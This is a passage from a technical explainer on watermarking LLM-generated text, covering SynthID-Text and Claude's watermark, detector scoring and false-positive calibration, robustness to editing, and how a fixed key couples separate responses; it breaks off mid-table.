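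None of the three tests with human readers could detect whether a watermark makes answers more alike, because nobody was shown two watermarked answers to the same prompt. Gemini users rated one answer at a time, DeepMind's raters saw one watermarked answer next to an unwatermarked one, and Goedecke's readers saw one watermarked answer out of three. A watermark that made Gemini give everyone nearly the same answer to a given prompt could have passed all three tests, as long as the answer was good.

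DeepMind examined this separately and reported in its paper that "both non-distortionary SynthID-Text and the Gumbel sampling baseline reduce inter-response diversity", although tournament sampling loses less diversity than Gumbel sampling for the same detectability. These results come from the settings listed at the start of this section, with a memory that lasts for one response.

### Does a keyed choice have to harm prose?

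Anthropic's announcement angered many people who care about writing. The most prominent was John Gruber, who argues in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. A careful writer, he says, would prefer either "He leaped at the chance" or "He jumped at the opportunity", and he wants a model to choose the best word every time. He reasons that a watermark must sometimes make the best word less likely, so "by definition it must make text worse". He dismisses the thumbs-up data because he thinks nobody clicks thumbs-down when a chatbot writes "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. 404 Media called the anger understandable, and the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis accused Anthropic of treating words as interchangeable.

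Aaronson replied that there is no inherent trade-off between watermarking and quality. He said Gruber was comparing the watermarked text with an original that never existed, because before the sampler draws, there is only "a cloud of probabilities". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers Gruber's intuition reasonable but mistaken. He concedes that if a model always gave the same output, a watermark would have to make it at least slightly worse. But models already choose at random, which leaves room to add a mark without changing the overall distribution. Daniel Jalkut argued in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that if all the candidates are acceptable to the model, favouring one over another is as likely to improve the text as to harm it.

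Gruber responded in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. He accepts that models choose at random and that this improves the results. But he points out that the watermark replaces randomness meant to improve the writing with randomness that serves another purpose, and he thinks this is highly unlikely to be harmless. He also notes that Anthropic watermarks code more sparingly because code has to be exact, and argues that good prose has to be exact too. He objects to a hidden mark that only the provider can check, even if quality doesn't suffer.

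The proof of non-distortion shows that watermarking need not make text worse. Averaged over all keys, every response has the same probability with the watermark as without it, so any method of scoring a single response gives the same average score, even one that strongly prefers "leaped" to "jumped". An ordinary sampler sometimes picks a word other than the best one, and a watermarked sampler does so equally often. The watermark is sparser in code because the model's probabilities leave less choice, and the same happens in prose wherever only one word will do.

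This answer holds for two candidates per match with repeated context masking, but would fail for the distortionary setting or a green list. Gruber's objection has some force against a green list, which is the method his first essay describes. Claude's watermark, however, appears to use the non-distortionary setting. The proof also has no bearing on his objection to secrecy, which is about who should be able to check a text.

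The proof's other limit is that it averages over keys, while a provider may use only one. This hardly matters to someone reading many different texts, because each new context brings new g-values, and the lucky and unlucky choices tend to even out. It matters more to someone who asks the same question again hoping for a better answer. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose either of two words, one of them clearly better, and the user generates the sentence twice and keeps the better version. With independent draws, the better word has a 75% chance of appearing at least once. Averaged over keys, that chance falls to at most about 55% with a 30-layer tournament that uses the same g-values both times, even though each sentence on its own still has a 50% chance of containing the better word.

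Aaronson's assurance that users can't tell pseudorandom choices from random ones has the same limit. It holds for someone who reads a single answer, but a person who collects many answers to one prompt may notice that they match too often.

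## Detecting the watermark and reading the result

Readers can't tell from a single answer whether it has a watermark, but anyone with the key can test for one. The detector needs the text, the key and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It doesn't run the language model, so a check takes little computation.

### The procedure

The detector repeats the first half of the sampler's work:

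1. It splits the text into tokens. It must use the model's own tokenizer, because a different one would produce different tokens and therefore different seeds.
2. For each token from the fifth onwards, it takes the four preceding tokens as the seeding context and hashes them with the key to recover the seed.
3. It recomputes the token's g-value in every layer.
4. It drops every position whose seeding context has already occurred in the text.
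5. It combines the remaining g-values into a score.
6. It compares the score with a threshold and reports a watermark if the score is higher.

The fourth step avoids two problems. If the sampler used repeated context masking, it left those positions unmarked, so scoring them would only add noise. And if the same five tokens occur twice, they produce the same g-values both times, so the detector would count the same evidence twice.

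### The mean score, with an example

The simplest score in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* is the average of all the g-values. For T tokens and m layers, it is

Score = (1/mT) × Σ g,

where the sum runs over every token and every layer.

Suppose 200 tokens remain after the fourth step. With 30 layers, they have 6,000 g-values in total. In unmarked text, each one behaves like a fair coin toss, so the average should be close to 0.5. The standard error, which measures how far the average typically differs from 0.5 by chance, is 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065.

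Now suppose the text averages 0.52, which means 3,120 ones instead of the expected 3,000. That is 3.1 standard errors above 0.5. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in 1,000.

Whether the detector flags this text depends on the false positive rate its operator will accept. Omidi and colleagues give the threshold as

1/2 + z/(2√(mT)),

where z is the number of standard errors that chance exceeds at the chosen rate. For a rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the threshold is 0.515, so the detector flags the text. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, z is 3.72 and the threshold is 0.524, so it doesn't.

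The calculation assumes that the 6,000 g-values of an unmarked text are independent, both between the layers of one token and between tokens. When He and colleagues treat the number of ones a token receives as a count of heads in fair coin tosses, they make the same assumption. It is reasonable for different contexts if the hash function is good, but it fails when text repeats. If the 200 tokens were one 50-token passage pasted four times and the detector kept the repeats, it would have only about 1,500 independent values. The true standard error would be 0.013, and unmarked text would reach 0.52 about once in 16 times instead of once in 1,000.

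### Weighting the layers

The mean score treats all layers equally, although the later ones carry less signal. A weighted mean gives the early layers more influence. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), which adapts SynthID-Text to carry a short message, uses weights that fall linearly from 10 to 1, rescaled to average 1. A g-value from the first layer then counts 1.82 times as much as it does in the plain mean, and one from the last layer 0.18 times as much.

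Unequal weights also make the score noisier. The weights above raise the standard error by 11%, so they help only if they raise the signal by more than that. The operator can still calculate the threshold from a formula, because the weights are fixed in advance and the g-values of unmarked text are still fair coin tosses.

### The Bayesian score

The Bayesian score compares how likely the g-values are if the text has a watermark with how likely they are if it doesn't. In the first layer of the earlier weather example, a watermarked token has a g-value of 1 about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked one. A 1 is therefore 0.66/0.5 = 1.32 times as likely with a watermark, and a 0 is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 times as likely. The detector multiplies these ratios over all tokens and layers. When a layer carries almost no signal, both ratios are close to 1 and the layer barely affects the result.

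The exact ratios depend on how often the two candidates in a match are different tokens, which depends on the model's probabilities. The detector doesn't have these probabilities, so it learns from watermarked sample texts how likely the candidates were to differ, given the token's g-values in the earlier layers.

Finally, the detector combines the evidence with a prior, its starting assumption about how common watermarked texts are, and produces a number between 0 and 1. This number is a reliable estimate of the probability that the text has a watermark only if the prior is accurate. Suppose the g-values are 20 times as likely with a watermark as without. The probability is then 95% if half of all texts have watermarks, but 17% if only 1% do. According to Omidi and colleagues, the prior comes from the labelled training texts, and the share of those that are watermarked may be very different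 from the share among the texts people later submit.

The Bayesian score is usually the most sensitive of the three. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, it detected every 1,000-token watermarked text at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, while the mean score detected 97.8%. The Bayesian score takes more computation and needs training, but its main drawback is that no formula gives its threshold, so the operator has to set one by scoring samples of human writing.

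### How much text is enough

Longer texts are easier to test because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the length. Signal strength also depends on entropy. The table shows how often a mean-score detector with 30 layers would catch a watermark at a false positive rate of 1%. The first column shows how far the average g-value exceeds 0.5 for each kind of watermarked text. The detection rates come from a normal approximation that treats the g-values as independent.

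| Average excess over 0.5 | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45% | 78% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 22% | 45% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 4% | 6% | 11% | 22% |

If the signal is halved, the detector needs four times as much text. At a signal of 0.005, detection is nearly hopeless in a 200-token text, since the detector would flag 6% of watermarked texts and 1% of unmarked ones.

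Nemecek and colleagues used the mean score to detect watermarked answers from two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of 200-token answers from each model, and 56% to 59% of 400-token answers. If every answer had carried the same signal, a rate of 39% at 200 tokens would have risen to about 70% at 400. The smaller increase suggests that answers differ a lot in entropy, and that some remain hard to detect even when they are longer.

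Other tests give much higher detection rates. Omidi and colleagues report that DeepMind detected 85% of 400-token answers from Gemma 7B with the Bayesian score. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* reports results for three open models that continued passages of web text. At a temperature of 0.7, the best standard score detected 97% of 200-token texts. At a temperature of 0.3, which leaves the sampler much less choice, the same kind of score detected 41%.

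That study also tried eight statistical tests that use the full distribution of the tokens' scores instead of their sum. At a temperature of 0.3, the best of them detected 64% of 200-token texts and 90% of 400-token texts. Part of the gain came from repetition, which is common in low-temperature text and makes the distribution of scores unusual. But some human writing is repetitive too, which could cause false positives. The false positive rate stayed close to 1% on 1,000 human-written web texts, but that may not hold for contracts or code.

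These results may overstate how easy it is to detect the watermark in Claude or Gemini, because the studies above used models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models. DeepMind notes that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

### Code, facts and proofreading

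Code is the clearest case of a weak signal. Nemecek and colleagues generated solutions to 364 programming problems with and without the watermark. A randomly chosen watermarked program had a higher score than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, compared with 50% expected by chance. For prose, the figures were 78% and 82%.

The watermark was hard to detect in the programs partly because the models had so little choice in what to write. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. The watermark should be easier to detect in a long program with many comments because, as Anthropic points out, comments leave room for arbitrary choices of wording.

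Short factual answers have the same problem as the "Mathematica" example, and so does proofreading. When Claude corrects someone's essay, it writes out the whole text again, so every word passes through the sampler. But it copies nearly all of the words, and each copied word is almost certain, so only the corrections involve much choice.

Suppose Claude corrects 20 tokens in a 1,000-token essay, and the g-values of the corrections average 0.52. The average for the whole essay would rise by only 0.0004, or 0.14 standard errors, which no detector could distinguish from chance. A translation by Claude does have a watermark, even though a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation.

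### Editing

With a four-token context, as noted earlier, replacing a random 10% of tokens leaves 59% of positions intact. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) calculated that a detector then needs about 2.9 times as much text. The detector can't distinguish intact positions from damaged ones, so it averages them together, and the signal falls to 59% of its original strength. The required length grows with the inverse square of the signal.

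A watermark remains detectable after light editing if the text is long enough and originally had high entropy. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, the best standard score failed to detect the watermark in 2.9% of 250-token texts after 10% of the words were randomly deleted, and in 6% after 20% were deleted. These texts were generated at a temperature of 1, which gave them a strong signal before editing.

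Paraphrasing by another model weakens the watermark substantially, and Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which translation removed it. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. Omidi and colleagues' theoretical analysis found the mean score less robust than the Bayesian score.

The EU code of practice requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but it acknowledges that detection may be less reliable at that length. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a detector that could return "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". When 10% of tokens were replaced, it returned "supported" for 24% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200. The simulation used only one tournament layer, and a 30-layer watermark would give more evidence at each length. The result still illustrates why requiring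 a watermark in short texts doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect it.

### The comparison with TextSeal

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) introduced a watermark from Meta that uses Gumbel-max sampling but switches at random between two keys. On 400-token answers from the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5, they found it easier to detect than SynthID-Text when the outputs were equally varied, across the settings they compared.

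Some of TextSeal's strength comes from its detector. It runs a second language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each token, then gives the most uncertain token a weight of 1 and the most predictable a weight of 0.1. This reduces the noise from tokens where the sampler had no alternatives, but the second model adds computation to detection.

The TextSeal detector also searches for marked passages within a longer document, such as an AI-written paragraph pasted into someone's own essay. If the 200-token example above sat inside 1,800 unmarked tokens, the average for the whole document would be about one standard error above 0.5, compared with 3.1 for the passage alone. Sander and colleagues report that their search still detected the watermark with high confidence when marked text made up a tenth of the document, while detectors that scored the whole document failed.

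Meta's researchers designed both TextSeal and this comparison, and independent figures don't yet show which watermark is detected more reliably. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, the detection rate on 1,000-token texts was 99.1% for TextSeal, compared with 97.8% for SynthID-Text with the mean score and 100% with the Bayesian score. But the TextSeal and SynthID-Text samples came from different models, which could easily account for such small gaps.

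### Do stated false positive rates hold?

The threshold formula for the mean score limits the false positive rate averaged over all the keys a provider might have chosen. A provider that uses one key for everything needs a limit for that key. For example, if a detector never flags human writing with 90% of keys but flags 10% of it with the rest, its average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider using one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human-written text in ten.

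*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues) tested 1,000 random keys by running detectors on 11 collections of text, usually with 10,000 documents each. The researchers set each detector to a false positive rate of 1% and counted a key as bad if its actual rate exceeded 1.5%.

The mean score for SynthID-Text performed well, with an average rate between 0.97% and 0.99% in every collection. No keys were bad on Wikipedia or on general web text, but 3.8% were bad on Python code and 5.1% on one collection of web pages. Documents in those two collections share long phrases, such as licence notices. If a key happens to give high g-values to a common phrase, the detector gives a higher score to every document that contains that phrase.

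Longer seeding contexts make such coincidences rarer. With textGrain, which also uses a context of four tokens, at most 4.5% of keys were bad in any collection. With TextSeal, tested with a context of one token, up to 14.2% were bad, because the words that follow "the" or "of" affect the score of almost every English text. OpenAI's detector for textGrain is not public, so the researchers built their own version from the company's technical report.

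The Bayesian score did much worse. The researchers scored 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and for each key chose the cutoff that flagged 1% of them. They then applied the same cutoffs to other kinds of unmarked text.

| Unmarked text | Wrongly flagged, mean score | Wrongly flagged, Bayesian score |
|---|---|---|
| New C4 web text | 0.98% | 1.12% |
| Wikipedia | 0.99% | 0.40% |
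| arXiv papers | 0.98% | 2.04% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.98% | 7.65% |
| Enron emails | 0.98% | 10.69% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.98% | 20.41% |
| Court opinions | 0.99% | 20.76% |
| Python code | 0.97% | 34.12% |

The Bayesian threshold worked on text like the samples used to set it, but not on other kinds of text. An unlucky choice of key can't explain the result for code, because the threshold worked badly there with all 1,000 keys. When the researchers set the threshold on web pages from one year and tested it on pages from later years, the Bayesian detector's error rate also drifted faster than any other text detector's.

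One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is the number of tokens the detector scores. Ones and zeros are equally common in unmarked text. With the ratios from the weather example, a 1 and a 0 together multiply the odds of a watermark by 1.32 × 0.68, or about 0.90, so each extra token tends to lower the Bayesian score of unmarked text. Code contains many repeated contexts, so a detector that drops them has fewer tokens to score, and unmarked code ends up with a higher score than unmarked web text of the same length. If this is the cause, a separate threshold for each number of scored tokens would help.

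For the mean score, a stricter threshold solves the problem. To keep the overall risk within 1%, the researchers ran the detector at a nominal rate of 0.0025%, which is 0.5% × 0.5%. If the false positive rate averages 0.0025% over all keys, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise the average would be higher. With this threshold, they found no bad keys in any collection. Detection of 1,000-token texts fell from 97.8% to 93.4%, and the drop was larger for shorter texts. In the 200-token example, the threshold would rise from 0.515 to 0.526, and the detector would no longer flag the text that averages 0.52.

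This fix requires a rate that holds for any kind of text, which the Bayesian score doesn't have. The researchers recommend against detectors that set their threshold from sample texts when a false accusation would be seriously harmful. They suspect that Google's deployed detector uses a version of the Bayesian score, because DeepMind's paper focuses on that score, but they couldn't confirm this. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published how it calibrates its detector, so the 34% figure applies to the open-source detector under these test conditions.

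### What a positive or negative result establishes

A positive result is evidence that a text contains more high g-values for one provider's key than chance would produce. How convincing it is depends partly on how common watermarked texts are. For example, a detector might catch 78% of watermarked texts and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 essays are watermarked, it flags 78 of them and 9 others, so about 90% of its flags are right. If only 10 are watermarked, it flags about 8 of them and 10 others, so most of its flags are wrong.

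Even a correct positive result doesn't establish who wrote the text. Anthropic's support page warns that Claude may have translated, summarised or proofread someone else's work, and that people may have changed the text or combined it with other material afterwards. A detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The result also doesn't identify the person who used Claude.

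You can conclude less from a negative result than from a positive one. A person might have written the text, or it might come from another company's model, which uses a different key and perhaps a different method. It might also come from Claude but be too short, too predictable or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected. Some of Claude's output never had a reliable watermark, because it came from an older model before Anthropic added support, or from one of the six listed models that may not mark text reliably at unusual sampler settings.

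A detector with only two answers can mislead. DeepMind's paper describes one that gives no result when the score is unclear, which lowers the error rate on the remaining texts. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's open-source detector uses two thresholds and returns "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain". Delbianco and colleagues recommend a similar scheme with separate limits for false positives and false negatives, because falsely attributing a text to a model can do more harm than missing a watermark.

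### Who can run the detectors

Most people can't yet check a text for Claude's watermark. Detection is in private preview, and Anthropic grants access on request to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses that have to check their own Claude output under the AI Act can also get access. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Its free Claude Content Checker is open to anyone, but it reads the signed labels attached to files and can't test a passage of text.

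Google opened a web portal in 2025 that highlights the parts of an upload most likely to have a watermark. It invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist (Google, *SynthID Detector*). Google DeepMind has since announced that it is opening the portal to everyone (*Google SynthID*), but it is unclear whether the public version checks text. The checks built into Gemini, Search and Chrome are for images, video and audio. Organisations can also register for early access to a detection interface for their own software, according to InfoQ (2026).

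*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that Google's public tools gave a yes-or-no verdict without a confidence value, whereas the open-source version of SynthID-Text shows the detection score. Anyone can run that version on text they have marked with their own key, but it can't detect watermarks in text from Gemini or Claude without the companies' keys.

The EU code of practice allows providers to restrict access to text detectors while they remain less reliable, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can use them. It also requires signatories to make their detection systems interoperable by 2 February 2027. Until access widens, a student or author accused of using Claude generally can't run the test on their own work and has to rely on Anthropic or an approved organisation to check it.

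## Why separate responses come out alike

Reusing g-values makes the watermark detectable, but it also makes the sampler favour the same words whenever a context recurs, even in another conversation. Responses are coupled when shared pseudorandom values make them agree more often than independent draws would.

### One key, one set of odds

The proof that tournament sampling is non-distortionary averages over all keys, but a provider may use only one. In Xiang Li's example, each key changes an even choice between "warm" and "cold" to 70% for one word and 30% for the other. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. But under any single key, two responses choose the same word with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.50 without a watermark.

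Coupled responses don't influence one another. Once the key is fixed, the tournament draws each response independently, but from a distribution that the key has shifted. Write P(a) for the model's own probability of giving answer a, and Pₖ(a) for the probability under key k. Two responses under that key both give a with probability Pₖ(a)². Averaged over keys, this is

E[Pₖ(a)²] = P(a)² + Var(Pₖ(a)),

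where Var is the variance across keys. The first term is the agreement you would get from independent responses, so the variance is the excess.

The excess is never negative, and it is zero only if every key leaves the probability unchanged. Any non-distortionary watermark that changes the probability therefore makes responses with the same key and context agree more often, on average over keys. A particular key can still reduce agreement. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the key lowers it to 0.81, agreement falls from 82% to 69%.

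### "Overcast" or "grey"

Anthropic says its watermark won't always bias Claude towards "overcast" or towards "grey", because either word may come up depending on the words before it. To test this, suppose the model gives each word a 50% chance and the tournament has one layer. In half of contexts, the two words have equal g-values and the odds stay even. In a quarter of contexts "overcast" has a 75% chance, and in the other quarter it has a 25% chance. Neither word has an advantage across many different contexts, so Anthropic's statement is correct.

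It fails when the same context recurs. For "today was cold and", the key has already determined which of these cases applies. If it is the 75% case, answers that reach those four words continue with "overcast" three times in four, for every user, as long as the key stays the same. With 30 layers, the less favoured word has, on average, at most about a 10% chance of being chosen.

When the keys are fixed, a context gives "a stable direction of preference among candidate words" (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). The size of the effect in Claude depends on settings that Anthropic keeps private, including when it masks repeated contexts.

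### The agreement calculation for two words

Suppose one word has probability p and the other has probability 1 − p, and let h = p(1 − p). Two independent draws can differ in either order, each with probability h, so they differ with probability 2h and agree with probability 1 − 2h.

A layer can do three things to p:

- With probability 1/2, the words have equal g-values and h stays the same.
- With probability 1/4, only the first word has a 1. Its probability becomes 1 − (1 − p)², and h becomes p(2 − p)(1 − p)².
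- With probability 1/4, only the second word has a 1. The first word's probability becomes p², and h becomes p²(1 − p²).

The last two values of h add up to p(1 − p) × [(2 − p)(1 − p) + p(1 + p)]. The square bracket simplifies to 2 − 2p + 2p², which is 2 − 2h, so the sum is h(2 − 2h). The average over all the cases is

h/2 + h(2 − 2h)/4 = h(1 − h/2).

For an even choice, h starts at 0.25 and falls to an average of 0.21875 after one layer. Two responses with the same g-values then agree 1 − 2 × 0.21875 = 56.25% of the time, compared with 50% without a watermark.

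With more layers, h varies from key to key, and the next layer's average h depends on the average of h². Because the average of h² is at least the square of the average h, applying h(1 − h/2) repeatedly to the average gives an upper limit on average h and a lower limit on average agreement.

| Layers | How often two responses agree on an even choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 56.25% |
| 10 | at least 78.8% |
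| 20 | at least 86.4% |
| 30 | at least 89.9% |

The true figures for 10 or more layers are higher, because the limit ignores how much h varies between keys.

Coupling matters less when the model already prefers one word. If two candidate words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two independent responses choose the same word 82% of the time, and 30 tournament layers raise that to at least about 92%.

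Small effects at single words add up over a passage. Suppose a response contains ten choices between two equally likely words. Two ordinary responses match on all ten about once in 1,000 times. With a shared key and 30 layers, they do so at least a third of the time, because as long as their words match, their contexts do too.

Other multi-layer watermarks also produce less varied responses as layers are added. Chen and colleagues extend DeepMind's analysis from tournament sampling to every distortion-free watermark built from several layers, and from one entropy measure to a wide class of them.

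### When two responses share a context

Researchers knew about this problem before providers started marking text under the EU rules. In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Wu and colleagues (2024) with showing that a limited supply of keys makes collisions inevitable, and that these collisions correlate the samples and bias watermarks meant to be distortion-free. Fu and colleagues (2024) observed that Gumbel-max sampling gives one fixed output for each prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) showed that a user without the key can detect a model's watermark by exploiting low variety across repeated queries.

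Deployed samplers nonetheless guard only against contexts that repeat within a response, on the assumption that collisions between responses are rare. But responses don't always drift apart. After two responses choose different words, their four-token contexts differ and their g-values are unrelated only until both responses write the same four tokens, which makes the contexts match again.

Fixed wording before an answer routinely leads the sampler to use the same g-values in separate responses. Suppose a model solves the same arithmetic problem twice, once by adding and once by multiplying. The two solutions may have no sentence in common until the words "The answer is", which follow a full stop in both. If the full stop and those words make up four tokens, the sampler then uses the same g-values for both answers. A field name in JSON, a structured format that programs read, has the same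 effect. Guo and colleagues call such passages template funnels.

A funnel is a run of tokens that every response writes before a decision. If the funnel is at least as long as the seeding context, the decision provably uses the same pseudorandom values in every response, regardless of what came before the funnel. This holds only if the context has not occurred earlier in any of the responses, because masking would then switch the watermark off. Adding random text to the prompt doesn't prevent the match when the seeding context covers only tokens from the response.

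The threshold was sharp in a simulation. Each response had 12 random tokens, a fixed template, and then a choice between three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The researchers measured agreement inflation, which is 0% when responses agree as often as independent ones and 100% when they always agree. With a four-token context and Gumbel-max sampling, inflation was 1.2% for a three-token template and 100% for a four-token template.

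Real responses have no such clean threshold, because they contain shared phrases besides the template. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned briefly about trivia questions before answering. Even with a single-token marker before the answer, inflation was 44% with a two-token context, 28% with four tokens and 9% with eight. The model had often already stated its answer in the reasoning, after a phrase that many responses shared. With the eight-token context, inflation roughly doubled once the marker was at least eight tokens long.

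Funnels can also link answers to different questions, because the g-values don't depend on the question. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice quiz and writes "The answer is (" before each letter. The key then gives the letter C the same g-values every time. This hardly matters when one letter has nearly all the probability, but when the probability is spread over several letters, the key favours the same ones on every such question.

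### Ten answers to one question

To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for ten responses to each of 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 school maths problems from GSM8K. They set the temperature to 1 and repeated the test with three keys. The watermark was the Gumbel-max sampler that comes with vLLM, widely used open-source software for running language models. The sampler uses a four-token context and masks repeats within a response.

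The researchers recorded how often all ten responses were identical, how often the most common answer was correct, and how well that answer's share of the vote predicted whether it was correct. They expressed the last as an AUROC, the chance that a question whose most common answer was correct has a higher vote share than one whose most common answer was wrong, with ties counting half. A score of 50% means the vote share is no better than guessing.

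| Task | Ten identical responses, without → with watermark | Majority answer correct | AUROC of the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
| GSM8K | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

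The watermark almost eliminated variety in short answers. No response tokens precede the first one, so vLLM fills the context with placeholders, and all ten responses start with the same pseudorandom values. Gumbel-max sampling then picks the same first token in each, which makes the next context the same too. The responses stay identical until a context repeats within them, and short answers usually end before that happens.

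When all ten responses are identical, the vote share is 100% whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't predict correctness. Identical responses also remove the benefit of voting. On average over keys, a single watermarked response is as accurate as an ordinary one, but ten copies of it are no more accurate than one. Across five models, taking a majority vote of ten ordinary responses raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 5.5 points over a single response. With a fixed key, the majority answer was 6.1 points less accurate than with ordinary sampling, enough to cancel that gain.

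The GSM8K responses were less alike because they were longer. Worked solutions repeat phrases and numbers, and whenever a context repeats, the sampler uses fresh random numbers, so the responses can diverge. By the time a response reaches "The answer is", the working has often determined the answer, so the shared pseudorandom values have little effect on it. The JSON format still lowered the accuracy of the majority answer by 4.5 points.

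Ministral-3-8B, a model from Mistral, showed the same effect as Qwen. With the watermark, the share of short-answer questions with ten identical responses rose from 5% to 99.6%, and the AUROC fell from 87% to 50%.

### What ten coupled responses are worth

Guo and colleagues also derived a formula for the agreement between two responses:

P(agree) = S₂ + ρκ(1 − S₂).

S₂ is the chance that two independent responses agree, which is the sum of the squared answer probabilities. ρ is the chance that both responses reach the answer through the same unmasked context, and κ is the chance that, if they do, they use the same pseudorandom values. With one fixed key, κ is 1. The remedies the study tested work by lowering κ.

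For the three answers in the simulation, S₂ = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If half of all pairs share a context under one key, agreement rises to 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.69.

The same quantities determine how reliable a vote is. With K responses, the variance of an answer's vote share is

1 + (K − 1)ρκ

times what it would be with independent responses. For ten responses with ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the factor is 5.5, so they estimate the model's probabilities about as precisely as two independent responses. With ρ = 1 the factor is 10, and ten responses are worth exactly one.

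Both formulas assume that the answer is a single token, that the answer probabilities are the same for both responses, and that equal pseudorandom values always give the same token. Tournament sampling violates the last assumption because its final draw is random.

For a choice between two words, the earlier calculation gives the correlation between two responses that share a context. This correlation is 1 − hₘ/h₀, where h₀ is the starting value of h and hₘ is its average after m layers. It can replace ρκ in the variance formula. When the two words are equally likely, the correlation is 0.125 after one layer, so ten responses are equivalent to about 4.7 independent ones. After 30 layers it is at least 0.80, and ten responses are equivalent to at most about 1.2 independent ones.

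### How far the result carries over to tournament sampling

The main results come from Gumbel-max sampling, but Guo and colleagues also tested a tournament with 30 layers, two candidates per match and a four-token context. They ran this comparison with their own sampler on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows averages for TriviaQA with reasoning first and in JSON, except for the first row, which covers only reasoning first.

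| Measure | Gumbel-max, fixed key | Tournament, fixed key |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical responses | 67% | 27% |
| Agreement inflation | 85% | 44% |
| Change in accuracy of the majority answer | −6.1 points | −3.7 points |
| Change in AUROC of the vote share | −28 points | −9 points |

The tournament roughly halved the coupling, but much of it remained. Independent responses to these questions were all identical less than 1% of the time on average, compared with 27% for tournament responses. If you treat an inflation of 44% as the correlation in the variance formula, ten tournament responses are equivalent to about two independent ones. Ten Gumbel-max responses are equivalent to 1.2.

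Coupling also hurts anyone who generates several answers and keeps the best. Across the models and formats in the study, tournament sampling reduced the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten answers by as much as 11.9 points, and Gumbel-max sampling reduced it by as much as 21.9 points.

SynthID can give different texts for the same prompt and key, so Sander and colleagues are right, in a strict sense, that it resolves the determinism of Gumbel-max sampling. But these measurements show that it is far from fully restoring variety.

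An inflation of 44% is well below the 80% that the calculation gives for an even choice after 30 layers. The difference could arise because the responses don't always reach their answers through the same context, many answers are longer than one token, and most choices aren't even. For a choice split 0.9 to 0.1, for example, the calculation guarantees an inflation of only about 58%.

The evidence from GSM8K is mixed. In six of the ten combinations of five models and two formats, the tournament clearly raised agreement, by as much as 40% on the inflation scale. In three others, all with Ministral models, agreement was clearly lower than without a watermark, by up to 14%. The tenth showed no clear change.

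A non-distortionary watermark can't lower agreement on average over keys, because the average excess agreement is a variance, which can't be negative. But the study used only three keys, and its confidence intervals for agreement treat those keys as fixed. The intervals show that the differences are unlikely to come from the choice of problems, but they don't show whether other keys would give similar results. The GSM8K figures are therefore weak evidence about the typical size of the effect. The TriviaQA results are more convincing, since agreement rose with every model in both formats.

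The researchers tested models much smaller than Claude or Gemini, at a temperature of 1 and without top_k or top_p, so the results don't measure how much watermarking would affect those two. When a model is more certain of its answers, the key has less influence on them, so watermarking would add less agreement, though the answers would also agree more to begin with. The mechanism still carries over, because it needs only a reused key, a recurring context and a next token that the model isn't already certain of.

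### Two models with the same key

Responses from different models can also be coupled. Two models that share a key and a tokenizer get the same g-values in the same context, even if they give the words different probabilities.

Suppose one model gives a word 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, with a single alternative in both cases. Without a watermark, they agree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. One layer with shared g-values changes this as follows:

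| g-values | How often | First model | Second model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.480 |
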